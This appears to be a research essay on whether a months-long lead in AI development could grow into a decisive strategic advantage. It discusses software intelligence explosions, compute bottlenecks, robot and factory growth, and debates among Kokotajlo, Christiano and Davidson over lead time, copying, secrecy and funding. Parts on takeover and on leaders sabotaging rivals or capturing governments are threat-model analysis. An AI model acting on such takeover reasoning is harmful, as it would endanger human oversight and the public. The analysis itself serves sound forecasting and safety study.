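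Researchers' own estimates vary even more. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity is not the same as the company's speed. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of 60 with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7.

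The research speedup factor predicts how a developer's lead will change, provided that the follower does not speed up by as much. A developer that does research twice as fast does not immediately have more weapons, money or chips.

### Output, robots and factories

Physical quantities are much easier to connect with military power, and they grow much more slowly. If world output grows by 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years, and a six-month lead amounts to 1.5%. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that pace the stock doubles every eight years, and a six-month lead amounts to about 4%. There is no comparable count of factories, but their number cannot grow much faster than the economy that pays for them for long.

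The revenue of AI companies lies between these physical measures and the technical ones. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold pace in 2026 up to the time he wrote. Revenue buys chips and staff, so it affects who can stay ahead. But like world output, it is a weak guide to who holds the best systems, because developers may not sell their best ones.

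| Quantity | Source and date | Doubling time | Worth of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | at 3% growth a year | 23 years | 1.5% more |
| Industrial robots in use | International Federation of Robotics, 2024 | 8 years | 4% more |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Epoch AI, 2024 | 8 months | 1.7 times |
| Computing power of the largest training runs | Epoch AI, 2024 | 5 to 6 months | 2 to 2.2 times |
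| Effective compute | the two Epoch estimates combined | 3.3 months | 3.6 times |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | Todd, 2026 | 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 50% time horizon, forecasters' estimate | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 50% time horizon, trend since 2024 | METR, January 2026 | 89 days | 4.1 times |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, September 2026 | none | about 7 points |
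| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | METR, November 2026 | none | about a year of ordinary progress |

None of the measured doubling times is close to one month, so a six-month lead does not currently give a 64-fold advantage on any of these measures. The table also makes it hard to choose a single yardstick. The quantities at the top have the clearest link to winning a war, but six months hardly matters for them, and the quantities that double quickly have a much less certain link.

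### The argument over output as a yardstick

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff uses world output. Kokotajlo objected to that choice in a later essay, arguing that the point of no return matters instead, the day on which people lose most of their ability to change how AI turns out. Faster economic growth and the point of no return are both effects of more capable AI, but they may require different capabilities and follow them after different delays, so anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why.

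He gave several reasons why the point of no return might come first. New capabilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. A political faction could draw its power from a single system that costs a million dollars a day, but AI won't automate ordinary jobs until it is cheaper than workers. Companies also need years to design products and build factories, and a conquest can be faster. Cortés took Mexico in two years. In something like a cold war, governments might keep their best research off the market, which would make growth a poor guide to who was ahead.

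Kokotajlo also appealed to history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, although world output had barely left its old trend on the figures he used. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth accelerated around 1850.

One commenter replied that the world figures don't reflect what was happening in Europe. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, while the world's grew by 0.09% and 0.18%. Population is only a rough stand-in for output, but the reply weakens the historical case, as Kokotajlo accepted. He agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output. He thought the share prices of AI companies would also be better, though still not very good. His argument about differing delays does not depend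 on the history and seems right, because a developer could gain a decisive advantage through software well before the effect showed up in national accounts.

In comments on Kokotajlo's earlier post about soft takeoff, another reader defended using output only to set an upper bound on the advantage needed. An AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably take over by direct military force, without unproven powers of persuasion or some hidden weakness in society. One can start from that share and lower the estimate according to how likely the easier routes seem. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could forecast growth well enough for this. He preferred to list the skills that might let one faction win and look for a measure of each.

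The bound is useful but less firm than it sounds, since a poorer country with nuclear weapons may be able to deter a richer one. It is also far away at present growth rates. A country with a quarter of the world's output would have to triple its economy relative to everyone else's to reach half, which takes a head start of 37 years at 3% growth. A six-month lead could get a country there only if its economy, or whatever it relies on in place of a larger economy, doubled in months instead of decades.

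## How short the doubling time could become

A doubling time of about a month, which no measured quantity has yet reached, might become possible if AI systems took over the research that improves them. Better systems would do more research, which would produce still better systems. This software feedback loop needs no new chips, so factories and power stations would not limit its speed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyzed this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI could do every task in AI research, and they held the stock of chips fixed to see how much progress better software could produce on its own.

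### How the loop speeds up

Part of the speed-up would come immediately from the size of the new workforce. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. After training a leading system, a developer can use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and they guess that the extra researchers could cut this to a month or two. But the first systems to match human experts may need a lot of computing power to run. If a system needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies will do the work of only a few thousand people.

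After that, progress could either keep speeding up or slow down. Each software improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months the chips can run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers and takes two researchers three months, and the third needs 18 papers and takes four researchers four and a half months. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs three papers and takes a month and a half. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the one before, and the efficiency curve goes to infinity after eight months.

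They summarise this balance in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. A doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so:

length of each doubling relative to the last = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and if r is 3, each takes 37% less time than the last.

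If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long (an r of just under 1.5), the doublings take 6 months, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 and so on. The first eight take about 25 months and make the software 256 times as efficient, and the ninth takes about one month. A developer with a six-month lead at that point is about 11 times as capable as its follower, not the 64 times that six one-month doublings would give, because the doublings in the previous six months were slower. Its advantage reaches 64 times roughly three months later, when a doubling takes 13 days. The modelled efficiency becomes infinite 30 months after the start.

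Even if r is below 1, a leader could still open a large gap for a while. If the first doubling after automation takes a month and r is 0.7, software efficiency grows about 30-fold in ten months and then slows. A leader that automates its research six months before the follower has about 14 times the follower's software efficiency when the follower automates. Six months later, it has about three times as much.

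### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort over a period when people did the research. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. In the table, the columns after r assume that the first doubling takes six months.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until a doubling takes one month | Gain in efficiency by then |
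|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 | never | none |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 | 82 | 360 million-fold |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 | 28 | 530-fold |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.77 | 22 | 120-fold |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | 0.61 | 13 | 12-fold |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.59 | 12 | 11-fold |

Eth and Davidson consider the image recognition estimate the most relevant of these, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r for language models is at least as high. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. Eth and Davidson divided the 28% annual growth in the efficiency of a typical class of algorithms on large problems by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which was about 7% a year. They advised readers to be especially skeptical of the result.

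If r is only slightly above 1, monthly doublings would take a long time to arrive. At an r of 1.1, software would have to become 360 million times as efficient before a doubling took a month, and getting there would take almost seven years.

Eth and Davidson first raised these figures to a range of about 1 to 4, because the data leave out gains from fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and from tools built around a model. Better software also gives AI new abilities, in addition to making it cheaper to run. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing number of chips to work with, whereas the loop has to run on a fixed number. At 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 71% as long, so under these estimates progress could either slow down or speed up.

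Eth and Davidson acknowledge another weakness in the figures. Image-recognition researchers measured the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that existing estimates of r rest on weak data and on models that leave out something important. They found the evidence for an r above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, and thought targeted experiments would do more to settle the question.

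### Whether chips would hold the loop back

Testing a new idea in AI usually means training a model with it, and that takes chips. If chips are scarce, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for missing chips, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. This describes how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. More researchers can stand in for more chips if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, research effort on a fixed stock of chips approaches a limit, however many researchers there are. They show that if σ is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this implausible, since it would mean that a constant number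 of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so researchers and chips looked like good substitutes. But researchers who work on larger models also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at close to the scale of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

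Both results depend on bold assumptions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong. The first value also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

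Monthly doublings could still be possible with a σ below 1. Suppose a company spends two thirds of its research budget on chips and one third on researchers, and gains an unlimited supply of AI researchers while its chips stay the same. By Whitfill and Wu's formula, research effort rises by at most 50% if σ is 0.5, fivefold if it is 0.8 and 38-fold if it is 0.9. If progress speeds up in proportion, a six-month doubling time falls to four months, five weeks or five days, respectively. These would be the shortest doubling times, because research effort could rise no further while ideas kept getting harder to find. A fairly small error in σ would therefore greatly change the predicted speed-up.

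Eth and Davidson had replied to the objection about chips before Whitfill and Wu published, arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a system as large as GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments of that size. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms also let companies build more powerful leading systems with the same chips, so the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its leading systems does not change.

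Eth and Davidson also replied that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate raises the number of useful experiments but leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. Extrapolation would weaken the bottleneck only if AI researchers kept getting better at it, which they might. They might also catch more mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and switch to methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts.

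Some algorithmic improvements may not work at all without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case they describe, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the computing power used in training. Beyond that limit, even a large algorithmic improvement would not help until the developer had more chips.

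### Harder ideas, long training runs and a ceiling

Ideas get harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that research effort rose while its productivity fell in a range of industries, products and firms. Since r already allows for this, it is not a separate objection. Progress can still speed up if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), writing, printing and digital networks helped in the past by letting more people work in parallel and share what they learned.

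If AI could find only the easy ideas, that would be a stronger objection to very short doubling times. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to the common observation that AI research agents pick only low-hanging fruit, and compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and each further 1% took a person roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The contest is one narrow problem that people had already worked on thoroughly,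 but an AI that took over all AI research would face many other thoroughly worked problems.

Training time is a separate obstacle. The largest runs take months, and capability cannot easily double every few weeks if each new system takes that long to train. Eth and Davidson argue that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain to put toward a more powerful system. They expect training times to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, though they call the question open.

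Software must eventually reach a ceiling, where r would be zero, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the ceiling just above human level. Humans are presumably only the first species on Earth clever enough for science. The first systems to automate AI research will also probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which leaves room for improvement. However, software must improve a great deal before a short lead becomes a large one. In the example with a factor of 0.8, a six-month lead amounts to a 64-fold advantage only after the software has become nearly 4,000 times as efficient as at the start.

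Individual parts of the software may reach their limits much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double. If AI speeds up only some of the steps in training a model, the remaining steps soon make up most of the cost, and growth speeds up only temporarily.

### Evidence from 2026

Everything so far assumes that AI does all of the research. Until it does, the work that still needs people limits the pace. A model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which better technology helps at this stage. More efficient AI does more research with the same chips, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. (The model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments.)

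Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. In their model, it is strong enough if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research (r), how strongly AI capability raises research effort, and how strongly algorithmic efficiency raises capability. They put r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. Data from Epoch AI imply that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The loop therefore keeps accelerating if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

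Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear gain in engineers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that its models made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure may be well below 9%. They concluded that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, although the loop seemed to be getting stronger.

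That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But research inputs may have grown much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists involved wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that their calibration is very loose and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

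Anthropic's staff have since put the gain at 12-fold, up from four. Taking both reports at face value, that rise amounts to 15% or more per point only if the models improved by less than about seven points in between. At recent rates, an improvement of seven points takes half a year on Epoch's index but only about three months on Anthropic's own version, which has risen faster. The two reports are roughly half a year apart, so the gain would be about 15% per point on Epoch's index and less than that on Anthropic's.

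The index has no doubling time of its own, but the figure of 6.5 points gives a rough one. Each doubling of effective compute corresponds to about 4.5 points. At 14 points a year, the leading models improve as if effective compute doubled every four months. At the 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index, the doubling time is two months or slightly less. The second estimate is less certain because Epoch's relationship comes from public models and may not hold on Anthropic's version. If it does hold, a six-month lead at Anthropic's pace is equivalent to having about nine times as much effective compute.

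Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. That would cut the recent doubling time of 3.3 months to 1.1 months. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, put the chance at 8%. These forecasts were made before the 2026 evidence, which would probably raise them.

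Other 2026 evidence also supports acceleration. In tests by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the Claude Mythos Preview model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as writing software, optimising algorithms and solving mathematical problems, while its other skills improve at the old pace. Algorithmic efficiency could then double every month while most of the abilities a government or an army would want from AI grew much more slowly.

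### Robots and factories

A short lead in AI would become a large lead in weapons or goods only if physical production followed a similar path. In the first of three stages that Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe in *The industrial explosion*, AI would direct human workers. They estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold within a few years, because workers would become about twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output and more people in manual jobs would double it again. If this took three years, output would double every 11 months, and a six-month lead would mean producing about 1.5 times as much as a rival.

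In the next stage, robots would do the manual work too, including building more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar think the whole stock of both could double about once a year with current physical technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used standard data on American industry to estimate a similar doubling time for the output of a fully automated economy. That is very fast by historical standards, but a six-month lead would still give only a 1.4-fold advantage.

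Much shorter doublings would need the third stage, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom. In a podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague William MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources would set. Those limits matter well before the doubling time falls to a week. If the stock of robots first doubled in a year and each later doubling took 0.8 times as long, reaching a one-week doubling time would take almost five years and 18 doublings. Starting from the 4.7 million industrial robots of 2024, the stock would by then exceed a trillion.

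Robot production currently takes much longer than a year to double. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time at about three years, with large differences between types of robot. Output cannot grow much faster than this until companies have built new factories. Most components are easy enough to obtain, but humanoid robots need high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement. The supply of these gears limits production to around 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current output. That limit is nearly five doublings away, or almost 15 years at the present pace, and Epoch AI expects it to rise as suppliers respond. If output doubled every year, producers would reach today's limit within five years, and gear makers would then have to double their output every year too.

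The country that leads in AI may not be the one that builds fastest. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might build faster, and whether one of them could lose the race to advanced AI and still come to dominate industry. The gap would be small enough to close. For example, if the leader's stock of robots doubled every 12 months and a rival that started half a doubling behind doubled its own every 10 months, the rival would catch up in two and a half years.

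## What counts as a lead, and whether it lasts when progress speeds up

A six-month lead is very valuable when capability doubles every month, provided the lead is still six months long once progress is that fast. People disagree about whether it would be, partly because they mean different things by a lead. A developer can be ahead in time, knowledge or resources, and a general speed-up affects each of these differently.

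### Time, ideas and resources

So far a lead has meant lead time, but a lead can also be in ideas or resources. A lead in ideas is useful knowledge that only the leader has, such as secret training methods that nobody else has discovered. A lead in resources is a larger share of the chips, researchers and money that go into AI.

A developer can have a large lead in resources but only a short lead in time, or none. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and it scored within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. It estimates that xAI used about 86 times as much as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. Epoch marks the OpenAI and xAI figures as speculative.

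Suppose that every developer in the world starts to work ten times as fast on the same day. Nobody's share of the resources changes, and the leader has exactly as many secret ideas as it had the day before. But its lead time falls to a tenth, because the follower now needs a tenth as long to find what it lacks:

lead time = ideas the follower lacks ÷ ideas the follower gains per year

A follower that lacks 90 ideas and gains 30 a year is three years behind. If it gains 300 a year, it is less than four months behind. To stay three years ahead at that rate, the leader would need 900 secret ideas.

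### Kokotajlo's model and the mistake in it

In his 2019 post on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo described a simple model of a race in which several projects look for innovations, each at its own rate. A project either publishes each innovation it finds or keeps it secret. Every project can use the published innovations and its own secret ones, so the project with the largest hoard of secret innovations always has the most to work with, even if the others together discover far more. If it also keeps discovering slightly faster than any rival, its lead over the second-largest hoard keeps growing.

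This was his answer to the objection that no project can out-innovate the rest of the world combined. A project that hoards its innovations does not have to, because it uses the world's published work as well as its own. He added that the model left out how innovations help a project make further ones, an effect that would widen the gap sooner.

He then imagined a takeoff in which the leader starts a year ahead. Spying, selling and leaks cut its lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that six months is worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. (He had assumed that AI progress would be 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution. At that speed six months is worth 5 to 50 years, so he must have had a larger speed-up in mind by that point, or made a slip.)

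In January 2021, Kokotajlo reported a more serious mistake, which he said none of his commenters had caught. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. A growing hoard does not guarantee that the leader stays a year ahead, or even six months, because when everyone discovers things faster, the follower needs less time to make up any given number of ideas.

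His corrected model makes each project's progress proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If no project shares its ideas, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. He compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car still passes every point on the ramp three seconds after the first.

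Real projects publish and sell much of what they discover. He wrote that if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, it is as if a strong wind pushing both cars equally supplied 90% of the first car's acceleration. The lead in distance grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

Suppose two cars set off from rest three seconds apart, and each engine adds 0.3 metres per second to its car's speed every second. The distance between the cars stands for a lead in ideas, and the time the second car needs to reach the first car's current position stands for lead time. Ten seconds after the second car sets off, the first is 10.35 metres ahead, and the second needs three seconds to cover that distance. Now suppose a wind starts when the second car sets off and adds a further 2.7 metres per second to both cars' speeds every second. After ten seconds the first car is still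 10.35 metres ahead, because the wind has pushed both cars equally far, but the second car is now moving fast enough to cover that distance in about a third of a second.

Kokotajlo concluded that a leader who produces only a small part of the world's progress would find it very hard to stay three years ahead throughout a soft takeoff, almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

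He had listed other factors that might lengthen or shorten a lead. Only the leader can use the innovations it hoards. It can lobby for rules that keep competitors out, it attracts talent and investors, and it may collect more data as more people use its products. But it loses income if it does not sell its innovations, and it may lose secrets to spies, hackers and departing staff. In 2019 he thought that the balance favoured a longer lead. After the correction he thought the lengthening factors would have to be very strong to outweigh the others. One reader replied that the core claim of his post still held despite the flaw, since a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed, but said his argument now pointed to something close to the opposite conclusion, that the more widely the takeoff is spread, the less likely such an advantage becomes.

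The wind matters less if the leader does a large part of the research itself. Kokotajlo thought that a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for this figure, but a larger share also helps the leader in the car example. If the engines supply 30% of the acceleration instead of 10%, the first car keeps about one second of its three-second lead.

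A shorter lead time can give the same advantage, because the capability ratio stays the same if the doubling time falls in proportion. A reader of the review asked whether winning depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and that he would like to see historical data on whether conquerors have needed fewer years of lead as the world has produced more ideas per year.

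### When the speed-up reaches the follower

If capability doubles every six months, a leader that is six months ahead is twice as capable as the follower. The table shows three possible outcomes if the leader's capability then starts doubling every month, perhaps because its AI systems have started to do its research. Each cell gives the capability ratio, with the lead time in brackets.

| Months since the leader sped up | Follower speeds up on the same day | Follower speeds up six months later | Follower never speeds up |
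|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (1 month) | 2 (6 months) | 2 (6 months) |
| 3 | 2 (1 month) | 11 (6 months) | 11 (21 months) |
| 6 | 2 (1 month) | 64 (6 months) | 64 (36 months) |
| 12 | 2 (1 month) | 64 (6 months) | 2,048 (66 months) |

After a year the leader has completed 12 more doublings. A follower that sped up on the same day has also completed 12, so it still trails by the one doubling it lacked at the start, which now takes a month. A follower that repeats the leader's curve six months later has completed one doubling in the first half of the year and six in the second, so it trails by six. A follower that never speeds up has completed only two, so it trails by 11 and would need five and a half years to reach the level the leader is at now.

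The claim that a six-month lead turns into a 64-fold advantage therefore assumes that the speed-up reaches the follower six months late, or never. Each month of delay adds five sixths of a doubling to the leader's advantage. If the follower speeds up one month after the leader, the ratio settles at 3.6. If it speeds up three months after, the ratio settles at 11. The length of the original lead matters mainly because it affects this delay.

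The follower might also speed up immediately but by less. If its doubling time falls to two months on the day the leader's falls to one, the ratio after a year is 128, which is worse for the follower than copying the leader exactly with a six-month delay. The ratio would also keep growing.

Which outcome is more likely depends on the cause of the speed-up. A published method, or a research tool that anyone can buy, speeds up everyone at about the same time, like Kokotajlo's wind. If the cause is a system that the leader keeps to itself, the follower has to build its own. The follower may never speed up if it cannot get the chips it needs or if the leader sabotages its work.

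The two developers may not even follow the same curve. A reader of Kokotajlo's review argued that each capability has its own easy discoveries and therefore its own burst of progress. Since developers start with different strengths, he could not imagine them all ending up in the same place. Kokotajlo took this to mean that progress would be jumpy, with some capabilities stagnating until somebody suddenly makes them very good. In that case, one developer could be six months ahead in writing software and six months behind in designing robots.

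### Whether copying speeds up too

Kokotajlo's original argument assumed that innovation would become 10 to 100 times as fast during a takeoff, while leaks and successful spying would increase only a little. He reasoned that the people involved would still be human, work in human institutions and use much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Spies and entrepreneurs smuggled early industrial technology out of Britain despite laws against it, but he thought that a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project.

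A reader of the 2021 review used the same point to argue against the correction. If leaks and spying depend more on social habits than on technology, they may not speed up much when AI progress does, and hoarding becomes easier. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but did not know whether it would outweigh the automatic shortening of its lead. He said only that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past.

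In an exchange with Davidson in 2025, he extended the argument from spying to ordinary imitation. If one country's progress became 100 times as fast, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as they do today to take its new products apart, work out how they were made and start producing them. By then the products would be obsolete, so copying them would have almost no practical effect. He also expected espionage to decline sharply, because once AI systems do all the research, no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team.

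Davidson questioned whether AI would speed up invention more than copying. Someone who copies a technology also has to design it, but starts with clues, such as the product itself, a demonstration or a published description. If AI can design things from scratch 100 times as fast, it should also design them from clues about 100 times as fast. He agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they account for only a small part of how technology spreads, and that selling and publishing probably matter more. For example, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of performance against the computing power used while answering. He thought the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

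Much depends on how the two speed-ups compare. Suppose copying a product takes a year today, so the copy is a year behind the original.

- If invention and copying both become 100 times as fast, copying takes less than four days, and the copy is still one year of ordinary progress behind.
- If copying becomes only ten times as fast, it takes about five weeks, and the leader makes ten years of ordinary progress in the meantime.
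- If copying does not speed up at all, the copy is a century out of date.

Kokotajlo, it turned out, had pictured followers without advanced AI, while Davidson had assumed that both sides had it. Kokotajlo accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil had superintelligent workforces of their own, technology might spread almost 100 times as fast. Davidson accepted that a follower with much weaker AI might fail to keep up. He estimated that in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped to write, a six-month gap would be about a million-fold difference in effective compute. He thought this might be equivalent to 1,000 times as many researchers, thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. That is about 20 doublings over the six months, or one every nine days.

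They still disagreed about whether followers would have strong AI in time. Davidson pointed out that a country can buy strong AI as well as build it. If two American developers were closely matched, competition might lead them to sell German companies a system good enough to copy American products. A single dominant developer would have a reason to forbid such copying. Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best systems, sell its second-best and use its advantage to slow its rivals down. Davidson expected followers to reach roughly equal AI once the software feedback loop reached its limits, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come.

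Neither had measurements of how much AI speeds up copying. Davidson's point about clues seems right when both sides have similar tools, but a follower's tools depend on how far behind it is. A follower that is one month behind copies with AI almost as good as the leader's, so its delay stays short. One that is six months behind in a very fast takeoff copies with far worse AI, and its delay may grow. If so, small leads would tend to shrink and large ones would tend to last, which resembles the two regimes in Sytsma's simulations of competing economies. Nobody knows how many months mark the boundary between small and large leads in AI.

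### Paying for secrecy

A leader can slow its rivals by publishing and selling less, but it then earns less money. Christiano argued in the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 post that inventors let other people use their inventions in exchange for money they can spend on inventing more, so a project that refuses to trade will end up with fewer inventions than its normal competitors. Refusing might make sense for a project that is already a large fraction of the world economy, but a small project grows faster if it sells.

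Rapid growth would make secrecy more expensive. If total spending on AI doubled every six months, a secret project with a fixed budget would have a quarter of its original share after one year and a sixteenth after two.

Kokotajlo had argued that a leader could rely on other people's money for about five years. At the time, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. After Christiano objected, Kokotajlo accepted that this might not work in a booming economy. Investors who could afford the leading project one year would be much poorer than those who could afford it the next, and the project's lead would shrink with its relative funding. He suggested that a government could avoid this problem because it can tax the whole economy, so its project's budget would grow along with everyone else's. The project could also use every public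 idea without selling any of its own.

Christiano largely agreed about states. As Kokotajlo quotes him, a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He remained sceptical about companies, because a company with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and he would call that a coalition of states. Kokotajlo had meant only that the company would have more computing power than any other single project. He also thought a company would not need to match a government's resources if it could gain control of the government, for example by lobbying with the help of advanced AI.

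Another reader of the 2019 post pointed out that a company can sell the use of a technology without giving the technology away, as Google does with its search algorithms. AI companies now do much the same by selling access to models they run on their own computers, and their revenue has grown very quickly. So Christiano's choice between money and secrecy is less stark than it looked in 2019. But a rival can train its own model on the answers it buys. It can also use the system it buys access to for its own research, which speeds up both developers at about the same time. A leader whose advantage comes from AI that does research can protect that advantage only by not selling access to that AI.

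### How far behind the followers have been

Aigazine reports that, in Epoch's data, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. If everyone had sped up at once, the gap between leaders and followers would have stayed the same in points and shrunk by almost half in months. If followers had sped up late, the gap would have stayed the same in months and almost doubled in points.

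Most measurements compare closed models, which are available only through the developer's services, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies. This comparison shows how long a capability stays out of general reach, but not how far the leader is ahead of its closest rival, which is usually another company with closed models.

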